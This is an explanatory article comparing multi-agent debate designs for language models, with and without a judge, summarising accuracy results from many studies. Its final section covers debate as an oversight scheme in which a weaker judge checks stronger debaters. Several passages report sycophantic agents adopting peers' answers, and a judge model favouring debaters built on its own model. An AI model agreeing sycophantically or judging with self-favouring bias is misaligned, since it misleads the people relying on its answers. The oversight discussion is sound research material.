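# Debate between language models with and without a judge: how the designs compare, and why many do not beat a single model

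## What multi-agent debate is and what "centralised" means

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question. Each then reads the others' answers and responds, for one or more rounds, and some rule turns the result into a single answer. The method in this form dates from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which copies of one model debated as equals, an arrangement the paper called a "society of minds". The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, with its search ending in July 2025.

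Those papers define debate differently. Du's agents work towards a common answer, while other early designs let the debate end in disagreement or treat a presiding judge as part of debate. Motger and colleagues define debate fairly broadly, as two or more AI agents discussing the same task in a way that lets them put opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a model reviewing its own work, one-way feedback, and teams whose members each do a separate part of the job.

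Papers commonly sort debates into "centralised" and "decentralised", but "centralised" has at least three meanings. A result for one of them may not hold for the others.

### Agents, rounds and the final answer

Here, an agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt (the instructions it receives) and its own context (everything it has read and written so far). Formal definitions are broader. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its reasoning policy (usually the language model), the tools it can call, its memory, and a function from its history to its next action. On exam-style questions, agents mostly don't use tools, so an agent is little more than a separate conversation with the model.

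Three agents can be three conversations with the same model. In 81.5% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey, all the agents shared one model. The copies still disagree because a language model picks each word partly at random. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) set the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, to 1.0 so that five copies of a model would not repeat one another.

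*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) gives the whole procedure in three expressions:

$$x_i^{1} = S_i(q), \qquad x_i^{t+1} = U_i\big(q,\; x_i^{t},\; X_{-i}^{t}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = A\big(X^{T}\big)$$

Agent $i$ first answers the question $q$ alone, using the step $S_i$. In each later round, it applies the revision step $U_i$ to the question, its own last answer and the other agents' last answers, $X_{-i}^{t}$. After round $T$, the final-answer rule $A$ turns all the agents' last answers into one. The rule may be a vote or a judge's decision, but the formula fits votes better because a judge may read the whole transcript, not only the last round.

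In the revision step, the experimenters paste the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and ask for an updated response. Choi and colleagues also show each agent its own previous answer and ask it to use the others' opinions "carefully as additional advice". There is no separate mechanism for argument, so any arguing happens in the agents' responses.

Papers number the rounds differently. *Beyond Answer Sharing* counts the first, independent answers as round 1, so a three-round debate contains two revisions. Choi and colleagues count those answers as round 0, so their three-round debate contains three revisions.

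### The methods that debate has to beat

Of the alternatives to debate, chain-of-thought prompting takes the least compute. It has a model write out its reasoning before answering. The instruction can be very short; *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "think step by step and then solve the task". Debaters normally write out their reasoning too (Du and colleagues built this into their evaluations), so a fair comparison is between debate and a single model that does the same.

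Majority voting collects several independent answers and picks the most common one. Self-consistency is majority voting over several samples of reasoning from one model. When all the debaters are copies of one model, voting on their first answers is the same procedure as self-consistency, so Choi and colleagues treat the vote as a debate with zero rounds. The vote is an unusually good control for debate because it removes the discussion but keeps the same agents and first answers.

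Debate takes more computation than voting. Five agents that vote produce five answers, while five that answer and then revise three times produce twenty, and the later prompts are longer because they contain the other agents' responses. But voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a letter. Two essays that make the same point in different words would count as different votes. For most tasks, Choi and colleagues have their agents put the final answer in curly brackets.

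Self-correction, which Du and colleagues call reflection, gives a model its own answer back and asks it to find and repair mistakes, without showing it anyone else's attempt. Kim and colleagues class it as a single-agent method because all the decisions still happen in one place, and it also fails Motger and colleagues' test for debate. Du and colleagues point out that debate can be seen as a combination of reflection and multiple agents. Debate without the other agents is self-correction, and debate without the revising is a vote, so comparing debate with both shows whether each part improves the result.

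### Who sees, who decides, and who takes which side

In the simplest arrangement, every agent reads every other agent's answer. Motger and colleagues found this in 72.2% of designs, a figure that includes all two-agent debates, where there is hardly any alternative. In a sparse design, each agent sees only a few neighbours' answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes both arrangements by giving each agent a "neighbourhood", which lists whose answers it can observe, including its own. In a hub design, the answers go to one central agent. Agents write simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and take turns in 42.4%. When they take turns, the first agent's answer can anchor all the later ones.

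*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) identifies three common ways to end a debate: a majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus, meaning that no agent still disagrees. Because the agents may never reach consensus, nearly all systems also cap the number of rounds.

Motger and colleagues examined 151 debate designs from 141 papers and found a judge in 38.4% of the designs. They define a judge broadly, as a single agent that produces the final decision by choosing a winning answer, aggregating the arguments, or determining whether the others have reached consensus. In a separate count of who holds final authority, the debaters held it collectively in 52.3% of designs and a judge held it in 39.1%. Another 4.0% were hybrids, which typically try for agreement first and use a judge if that fails. These percentages count each published design equally,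 however influential it is, and don't measure how often people use judges in practice.

The remaining choice is whether agents argue for the answer they reached or for a side the designer assigned. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* assigns sides. One agent receives an existing answer and is told that it believes this answer is correct and should give reasons. The other receives those reasons and is told that it disagrees. *iMAD* (2025) assigns sides less strictly, telling the negative side to "disagree when warranted" and allowing it to say that it agrees.

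When agents choose their own positions, disagreement is some evidence that the question is hard or that one of them has made a mistake. An agent told to disagree will do so whether or not it has a reason to, and the judge has to discount for that. The benefit of telling agents to disagree is that the judge hears objections that no agent would have volunteered.

### Three designs under one name

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses "centralised" for a debate with a judge. Its example is a design by Liang and colleagues with two debaters and one judge, which it contrasts with Du's society of minds, which has no judge. A judge is defined by its power to make the final decision, but how much it reads, and when, differs between systems. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study using logic puzzles, a supervisor receives the complete history, including who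 agreed with whom and their stated reasons, and then rules once. In *iMAD*, the judge reports after every round, and its reports go into the transcript that the debaters read next, so it steers the debate as well as deciding it.

Choi and colleagues use "centralised" differently, for a design in which a central agent aggregates the other agents' responses in every round and generates the updated response itself. This agent resembles an editor more than a judge, since it can write an answer that no other agent proposed, and what it writes shapes the rounds that follow. Their decentralised and sparse designs differ from the centralised one in who reads whose responses. These distinctions don't determine who decides the final answer, so an all-to-all debate with a judge at the end would be decentralised in Choi's sense and centralised in Yao's.

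*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a paper on turning business problems into mathematical optimisation models, uses the third meaning. In its experiment on "centralized" judging, a judge picks between finished solutions from two teams that never communicate. The judge is a selector, and the system is a single round of independent answers in which the judge's choice replaces the vote. Confusingly, the paper's introduction uses "centralized debate" to mean an exchange of arguments under a moderator who evaluates them. The experiment did not test a judge who had heard a debate.

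*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) raises a more general form of this problem, which is that comparisons between multi-agent systems often change several mechanisms at once. It therefore treats the peers' interaction and the selection of an answer as separate phases. Adding a selector changes only the selection, but a debate followed by a judge adds both phases, so a gain over a single model could be due to either.

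Kim and colleagues use "centralised" in a related sense that also causes confusion. Their centralised system has an orchestrator that divides a job among workers and gathers their findings, and the workers do not communicate with each other. This is not a debate by Motger and colleagues' test, but Kim and colleagues' *decentralised* system, in which every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds, clearly is one.

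### One question through four designs

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a school maths problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

Two agents first work on the problem separately. One gets 595. The other sets up a wrong equation, tries out values for the number of rubies and gets 225. A vote now would be tied. In the peer debate, each agent then reads the other's working. The mistaken agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but keeps part of its error, also subtracting 35 from the emeralds, and gets 560. The other agent stays at 595. After one more exchange, both give 595 and the debate ends.

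The converted agent's last message contains no new arithmetic, only a statement that it has reviewed the solutions and agrees. It may have followed the sums, or it may have shown sycophancy, which means agreeing for the sake of agreement rather than because of the evidence. The outcome is the same here because the other agent was right. If the other agent had been wrong, a sycophantic agent would have adopted the error, while one that checked the sums could have caught it.

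Du and colleagues used no central agent on this problem, but we can work out how each centralised design would handle it. A judge who came in after the second set of answers would read two totals, 560 and 595, with their working. The judge could notice that only one agent had changed its answer, check what happened to the 35, and announce a result. Assigning the agents sides would change the transcript. If the first agent had to defend 595, its opponent would have to argue for some other total, even though 595 is correct.

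A hub would take the opening answers, 225 and 595, and write an updated one itself. If it checks the sums, it writes 595, but it could instead blend the two solutions, as the mistaken agent did in the real peer debate, and 560 would become the group's working answer. In the peer debate, 560 was only one agent's answer, and the other agent could contradict it directly.

A selector would receive 225 and 595 as finished answers and choose one. It could not make the mistake of returning 560, since neither agent had submitted it. But if the two agents had submitted 225 and 560, no selector could have returned 595. Lin and colleagues make the same point about their own judges, which are limited to the candidates they receive.

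### Better answers, or better checking

So far the aim has been a better answer. Debate also has an older aim, which Lin and colleagues trace to a 2018 AI safety proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. In that proposal, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge so that the human can check claims that would be hard to assess unaided. The judge is weaker than the debaters by design. Removing the judge to see whether accuracy improves would miss the point, because the debate is meant to help the judge.

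The two aims call for different tests. If the aim is a better answer, debate should be compared with self-consistency or another single-model method that uses similar compute, and a judge is optional and should be kept only if it helps. If the aim is oversight, the comparison is between a judge who has heard the debate and the same judge without it. A vote among the debaters can't replace the judge in that case, because it is unclear whether the debaters can be trusted. Some experiments deliberately give the debaters more expertise than the judge. Motger and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which two expert debaters argue before a non-expert judge, one for the correct answer and the other for the strongest wrong one. Averaging the debaters' accuracy here would be meaningless, because one of them was told to argue for a wrong answer.

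Since 2023, most researchers studying debate have used it to get better answers. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers who used debate this way at first kept the third-party judge from the safety proposal. Some later designs may have a judge only because that proposal had one. Du and colleagues left the judge out.

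## The case for debate among equals

Without a judge, the debaters have to correct one another. Du and colleagues compare this to checking an exam answer by solving the problem in two ways. If the results match, we can be more confident in the answer, and if they differ, at least one solution contains a mistake. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right 78.4% of the time, before any discussion. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, but advocates of debate expect discussion to add to it. Agents that read each other's working can find the step where they diverged and correct it, whereas a vote helps only if the agents that made the mistake are outnumbered.

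Peer debate also prevents any single agent from deciding the answer alone. If a judge misreads the arguments, the system gets the question wrong, whatever the debaters concluded. In a three-agent vote, one mistaken agent loses 2–1 unless it persuades another. Agents do sometimes conform to their peers for no good reason, but an error still has to spread to another agent before it decides the outcome.

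The most interesting claim is that a group can reach an answer that none of its members started with. Du and colleagues give an example with two different models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When she is 40% of the way through, her computer forces a restart that takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again. ChatGPT counted the 40 minutes she had lost but added time only for the remaining 120 GB, and got 120 minutes. Bard correctly calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but miscalculated what Carla still had to download and gave a total of 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 to get the correct answer, 160 minutes. A vote on the first answers could not have produced 160. However, ChatGPT might have found its mistake by rereading its own work, so this example doesn't prove that Bard was needed.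 Lin and colleagues report similar recoveries with their optimisation system, Agora-Opt.

The new answers that agents reach during debate can also be wrong. In another of Du's examples, two copies of ChatGPT calculated how many toys per hour a factory worker made. Their first answers, 22 and 2, were both wrong. In the next round, one of them found the right answer, 18. The other then made an algebra mistake and got 3.6, and the agent that had been right agreed with it.

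### How the original procedure works

Du and colleagues use the basic cycle, in which each agent answers alone, reads the others' full responses and revises its own. In the maths tasks, the prompt repeats the problem and includes an instruction to use the other solutions "as additional information". The agent must check the other responses and refine its own in the same reply. The method doesn't need access to a model's internals, so it works with commercial models that only return text.

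Small changes in the prompt affect the debate. Du and colleagues compared a short version, which asks for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", with a longer one that calls those opinions "additional advice". With the longer version, agents held on to their own answers for more rounds before agreeing, and the answers they agreed on were better. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable" in general and suggest that training on human feedback may be the reason.

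The procedure's last step is less definite. Du and colleagues report that their agents almost always converged on a shared answer, but nothing guarantees this. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024; a different Du) specifies a majority vote if the agents still disagree after the last round.

Du and colleagues cite *The Society of Mind*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, as an inspiration. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to think, and that intelligence comes from how they interact. Du and colleagues borrow his general idea that interacting parts can do more than any part alone, but they use a different design. Minsky's agents are simple and do different jobs, while the debaters are complete language models, usually identical, that all attempt the whole problem and discuss it in English. The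 book is therefore not evidence that debate between such models should work.

### What the first experiments found

Du and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, mainly with three agents and two rounds. The three reasoning tasks were evaluating arithmetic expressions containing six numbers, solving school maths problems from GSM8K, and choosing the best next move in chess, which a chess engine scored. The three tests of factual accuracy were giving facts about well-known computer scientists, answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU, and naming a legal chess move. The results below are percentages, except for the chess engine's scores.

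| Task | One agent | One agent, self-correcting | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Best chess move (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not run | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | not run | 71.1 |
| Legal chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | not run | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task. Self-correction made the model worse on GSM8K and MMLU, so having the model review its own answer can't explain the gains there. The strongest evidence that debate beats a plain vote comes from arithmetic, where it led by almost 13 points. On GSM8K it led voting by four problems out of a hundred, which could easily be luck.

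The baselines were also rather weak. Du and colleagues did not give the vote extra samples to make up for the debate's greater use of computation. They left voting out of the factual tests because they found the responses hard to compare, which is true of biographies, but MMLU answers are letters, so a vote would have been easy. The biography scores also missed some errors, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, because ChatGPT checked each biography against a list of known facts, and an invented fact about something not on the list did not lower the score.

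They also tried larger or more varied groups. Arithmetic accuracy rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a mathematician, raised MMLU accuracy from 71.1% to 74.2%. On 20 school maths problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 in debate. Twenty problems are too few to establish much, but later researchers adopted the idea of mixing models.

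### Reading fewer answers

In the original design every agent reads every other agent, which becomes expensive as the group grows. Li and colleagues tested whether all that reading is necessary. They describe a group as a graph, with a link between any two agents that can read each other, and measure its density as

$$D = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of links. With six agents there are 15 possible links. If each agent reads only its two neighbours in a ring, there are six, so $D = 2/5$.

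Li and colleagues gave every arrangement the same first answers, so that any difference had to come from the discussion. On 100 algebra problems with GPT-3.5, self-consistency scored 60.0%, the fully connected debate 64.0% and the ring 66.0%. The ring used 41.5% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads, for which users pay) than the full debate. On GSM8K, the full debate and the ring both scored 84.5%, against 80.0% for self-consistency, and the ring used 43.6% fewer input tokens than the full debate. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily as they removed links; on the algebra problems it went from 64.0% to 67.5%, 63.0% and 66.0%. It is safer to conclude that agents can read much less without an obvious loss of accuracy than that reading less makes them more accurate.

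Li and colleagues offer reasons why it might. They gave single agents prepared sets of two to five solutions, with varying shares of correct ones. Seeing more solutions helped when most were right and misled the agent when most were wrong. A dense network would therefore help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, but they tested this on only three questions. They also found that agents rarely change their minds once the whole group agrees, and that sparse groups take longer to agree, which gives a minority more time to make its case.

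Researchers have since built more complex ways of choosing the links. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), for example, sets them during the debate according to the agents' confidence, disagreement and past reliability. The added complexity may not help much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, ran debates with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, each reading two others, on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 76.3% with fixed neighbours, 76.3% with links learned from other questions, and 76.9% with two peers drawn at random each round.

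Stopping early mattered more. Random-peer debates that ended at round 3, after two revisions, scored 77.3% and used about a fifth of the tokens of debates that ran for 14 rounds. Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on four models, and stopping at round 3 gave the best average for three of them, including the newest, GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-4.1 was the exception, mostly because it did worse on GSM8K. Every method in the main comparison is a debate, so we can use the results to run a debate with fewer tokens, but not to decide whether to run one. GSM8K is also now a poor test for finding gains, since every debate with Luna scored above 97% on it.

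### Different models and stated confidence

Peers catch each other's errors only if they make different ones, which suggests using different models. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. Then, for up to three rounds, each model reads all the answers, explanations and scores, grouped by answer to show which answers have support. Where the data allow, the prompt also includes a few human explanations that had changed another model's wrong answer to a right one, as examples of how to persuade that model.

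A weighted vote gives the team's answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ its stated confidence, and $f$ a function that corrects the confidence scores. The rule adds up the corrected confidence behind each answer and picks the one with the largest total. If two agents with corrected confidences of 0.3 and 0.4 choose A and a third with 0.9 chooses B, then B wins.

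This gives up some of the protection that equal votes provide, because one confidently wrong agent can now outvote two hesitant ones that are right. When Du and colleagues asked agents how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even on questions where copies of the model disagreed, which is why ReConcile needs the correction. The discussion also stops as soon as everyone agrees, so the weights matter only when the models are still divided. Chen and colleagues found that a plain majority vote worked nearly as well.

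On a test of reasoning about dates, ReConcile beat the best earlier debate method by 11.4%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, it beat GPT-4 by 3.4% without using GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also used a fairer control than Du's by giving self-consistency the same average number of model calls as ReConcile. But the earlier debate methods in the comparison used only copies of ChatGPT, so part of ReConcile's lead over them comes from using better or more varied models. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of ReConcile's components, the variety of models contributed most.

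### What agents see and when they speak

In Du's procedure, agents write at the same time and see only what the others wrote in the previous round. When agents take turns, later speakers can also respond to what others have written in the current round. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared these arrangements. Three small models estimated how 20 news events would affect US inflation, over two rounds, with five repetitions per event. In one version, agents could see what others had said in the current round. In another, they saw only the previous round. A third version also used the previous round, but a judge model scored the agents, tended to let the better ones speak earlier, and silenced the lowest-ranked one. In the control condition, agents never saw each other's work.

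The study measured how much the agents' forecasts converged, using the proportional fall in their variance from the first round to the last. It did not measure whether the forecasts were right.

| Arrangement | Agreement gained (0 to 1) | Turns that responded to a peer by name |
|---|---|---|
| Current round visible | 0.43 | 32% |
| Previous round visible | 0.36 | 28% |
| Previous round, judge orders and silences | 0.65 | 26% |
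| No contact | 0.33 | not applicable |

The two versions without a controlling judge did not differ reliably from each other and, more surprisingly, neither produced reliably more agreement than no contact. Only the judge-controlled version did, and it is hardly a debate among equals. Some of its extra agreement may come from removing the agent whose forecast was furthest from the rest. A judge also picked the better of two drafts for every turn in all four conditions, so none was entirely free of a judge. The result suggests that convergence is weak evidence that agents influenced each other, and even weaker evidence that they learned anything.

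Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on speaking order in *Voting or Consensus?*, because they measured accuracy. In their standard set-up, agents spoke in turn, and the later ones mostly polished the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. Making every agent write an independent first draft raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. Removing the conversation, so that agents saw only each other's solutions from the previous turn, raised it by an average of 7.4 points under the voting rules. This design is very close to the one Du and colleagues used in 2023. The results fit the advocates' argument that peers need to make their mistakes separately before they can compare them.

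In the same study, adding agents improved accuracy slightly, while longer discussion before voting tended to reduce it. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that extra compute should go to more agents rather than more rounds.

### How a debate ends without a judge

A debate without a judge can end when the agents agree, when they vote, or when they run out of rounds. Tillmann also describes a design in which individual agents leave early, once they have given the same answer twice. He cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of several options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. From this he infers that no decision rule for debates can be optimal. That seems too strong, because the theorem is about reconciling preferences, while agents solving a maths problem are estimating a fact. Their decision rules can be judged by how often they return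 the right answer, which experiments can measure.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules. Three agents with expert personas, all using the same Llama 3 model, discussed questions from six benchmarks. Three of the rules required consensus: agents say whether they agree with the previous message, and the debate ends once enough of them do. The thresholds were more than half, more than 66%, and all of the agents. With three agents, the first two thresholds both require two to agree, so these rules are nearly the same, and debates under them stopped at almost identical times.

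The other four rules were votes, which began after the third round. Each agent could

- vote for one solution,
- rank all the solutions,
- divide up to 25 points among them, or
- approve as many as it liked.

If a vote was tied, the agents talked for another round and voted again. If the fifth round produced no decision, the system used the first agent's solution. Approval voting worked badly because the agents approved nearly everything, and 59% of its debates on MMLU never reached a decision. The voting averages below exclude approval voting.

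| Benchmark | 8B: one agent | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
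| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

"8B" and "70B" are the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and "one agent" means a single model using chain-of-thought prompting. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test scored with partial credit. The other numbers are percentages of correct answers.

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the smaller model's results that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points on average, and consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. They suggest that voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, while consensus makes several agents check each fact.

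The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the average suggests. Two thirds of the 13.2 points come from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, and the appendix implies that the smaller model failed to follow the instructions there under consensus. With the larger model, consensus was slightly ahead on MuSR. On StrategyQA, there was almost no difference at either model size. On SQuAD, voting did better on questions that had an answer in the text, and consensus did better on questions that had none. The experiment also changed more than the decision rule, because debates that ended in a vote averaged 3.38 rounds and those that ended in consensus averaged only 1.42.

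The evidence for debate is also weaker with the larger model, where voting beat the single agent on two of the six benchmarks and consensus beat it on one. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that a stronger model makes fewer of the random errors that a second agent could catch.

Voting has a more basic problem when there are only two debaters. Two agents have a majority only when they agree, which makes the vote unnecessary. When they disagree, the vote is tied. In Du's gem problem, one agent had corrected most of its error, but the two answers were still 560 and 595, so a vote at that point would not have produced an answer.

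Tossing a coin gives an answer but gains no accuracy. If each agent is right with probability $p$, independently of the other, then both are right with probability $p^2$ and exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. The coin picks the right answer in half of the second group, so the pair is right with probability

$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

which is the accuracy of one agent working alone. Two agents can only improve on that if the discussion changes their answers for the better or if the tie-break contains some information about who is right. Confidence scores might contain it. Always falling back on the first agent, as Kaesberg and colleagues did with three, would give that agent the casting vote. A third debater makes ties less common, although three agents can still give three different answers. The other option is to add a third agent that gives no answer of its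 own and only decides between the two, which makes it a judge.

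## The case for debaters and a judge

When two debaters disagree, they need something better than a coin to break the tie. A judge can break it, and the gain depends on how often the judge picks the right side. If the judge picks correctly in a fraction $j$ of the disagreements, two independent debaters who are each right with probability $p$ on a two-answer question give the right answer with probability

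$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,j$$

With $p = 0.7$, a judge who is right in 70% of disagreements raises accuracy to 78.4%, the same as a vote among three independent agents. A judge who is right in 90% of disagreements raises it to 86.8%. Using the third agent as a judge is therefore better than using it as another voter only if choosing between two argued answers is easier than answering the question.

Judging an answer should often be easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, for example, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. The judge also sees each debater's criticism of the other's work, which a model solving the problem alone does not. And a debater's first attempt stays in its context for the rest of the debate and can bias it toward that answer, while the judge starts without an answer of its own. This last advantage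 shrinks if the judge is another copy of the debaters' model, because it may be prone to the same mistakes.

Judges can also choose between translations and other free-form answers, which a vote can't count.

### Two sides and a moderator

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) used a judged debate to try to fix a failure of self-correction that they call "degeneration of thought". Once a model is confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas when it reviews its own work, even if the answer is wrong. Translation was one of the two tasks they chose for the debate. Yao and colleagues later used this design as their example of a centralised debate.

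A geometry puzzle illustrates this. A small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius, and the task is to find how many times the small circle turns. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, but the correct answer is 4, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. In the example, a model answers 3 and then reviews its work. The review confirms its reading of the problem and its formula for circumference, and expresses confidence in 3, but does not check whether dividing the circumferences was the right method. In the debate, an opponent points out the extra turn and the judge accepts 4.

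The debate has an affirmative side, which answers first, and a negative side, which is told that it disagrees and asked to give its reasons and its own answer. They speak in a fixed order, and each sees everything said so far. After each round, the judge decides whether the correct solution has emerged, and the debate ends if it has. If the judge has not found a correct solution after three rounds, it must extract a final answer from the whole transcript.

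Liang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, so the debaters' disagreement has to come from their assigned sides, not from random sampling as it did in Du's debates.

### What the judged debates achieved in 2023

The translation test used 1,000 Chinese sentences that are easy to mistranslate into English. In one, an army is told to "eat up" an enemy division, meaning destroy it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both translated the phrase literally, as did GPT-3.5 after reviewing its own work, but the debate produced "eliminate". The other test used 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the one about the circles. The table lists arithmetic scores as percentages and translation scores as professional translators' ratings from 1 to 5.

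| Method | Arithmetic | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous grammar | Ambiguous grammar, context needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| GPT-3.5, self-correcting | 27.5 | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 29.5 | not run | not run | not run |
| GPT-3.5, judged debate | 37.0 | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4 | 51.0 | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

In arithmetic, the debate solved 15 more puzzles than self-consistency but far fewer than GPT-4. Liang and colleagues stress that GPT-3.5 with debate beat GPT-4 at translation. Its lead was clear on ambiguous words but only 0.04 and 0.02 points on the other two types. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest.

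The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge. Liang and colleagues did not run the same debate without one, and having an opponent may have been enough. Their best evidence for the judge is that translations were better when it chose when to stop than when every debate ran for a fixed number of rounds. With a fixed number, quality was highest after one round and fell as the debates went on. When the judge chose, most debates ended after one round.

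The quality of the judge's model mattered less than that of the debaters' model. With GPT-3.5 debaters, replacing a GPT-3.5 judge with Vicuna-13b, a much weaker open model, lowered the translation score from 3.69 to 3.47. With Vicuna debaters, the score was only 3.25 even with a GPT-3.5 judge, so the stronger judge did not make up for weaker debaters. Adding debaters lowered the score to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read about a tenth of the transcripts and found that the debaters lost track of each other's views as the text grew longer.

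Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement. The debaters needed some encouragement to oppose each other, but translation quality was not at its best when the prompt required them to disagree on every point, which led them to disagree 98.8% of the time. Liang and colleagues suspect that such debates become about winning. Another, simpler explanation is that when a debater objects to everything, the judge can no longer use its objections to find the problem.

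Finally, Liang and colleagues report that a judge favours a debater that runs on the judge's own model. With GPT-4 as judge, they ran 200 debates with GPT-4 as the affirmative side and GPT-3.5 as the negative, and 200 with the sides swapped. GPT-4 won 120 to 77 as the affirmative and 136 to 52 as the negative. Liang and colleagues treat this as bias and recommend that the judge share its model with all the debaters or with none. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, so a fair judge would have favoured it too. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to run the same debates with a GPT-3.5 judge.

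### Why a lie should lose

The older argument for a judge comes from the oversight proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes a game for training AI systems. Two agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

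"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration for every destination, but can assess each one the debaters raise. If Alice had opened with a poor destination, Bob could have won by naming a better one.

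A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Alice states how many prime numbers there are among roughly the first million whole numbers. She must also state how many are in the lower half, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these figures must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions they disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge has to do only some addition and one test instead of a million tests.

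Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let $H$ be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, $H$ can answer only the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution for $H$ to check, the pair can handle the class NP. In a debate with one statement each, Alice is right about question $q$ if

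$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

that is, if she can make a statement $x$ that convinces the judge whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. Letting the number of turns grow polynomially with the question extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for whom perfect debaters would produce the right answer.

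Human judges are not algorithms, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They are also frank about what it needs:

- The judge must be able to follow the final step, and must not simply side with whichever debater confirms a prior belief.
- The debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute.
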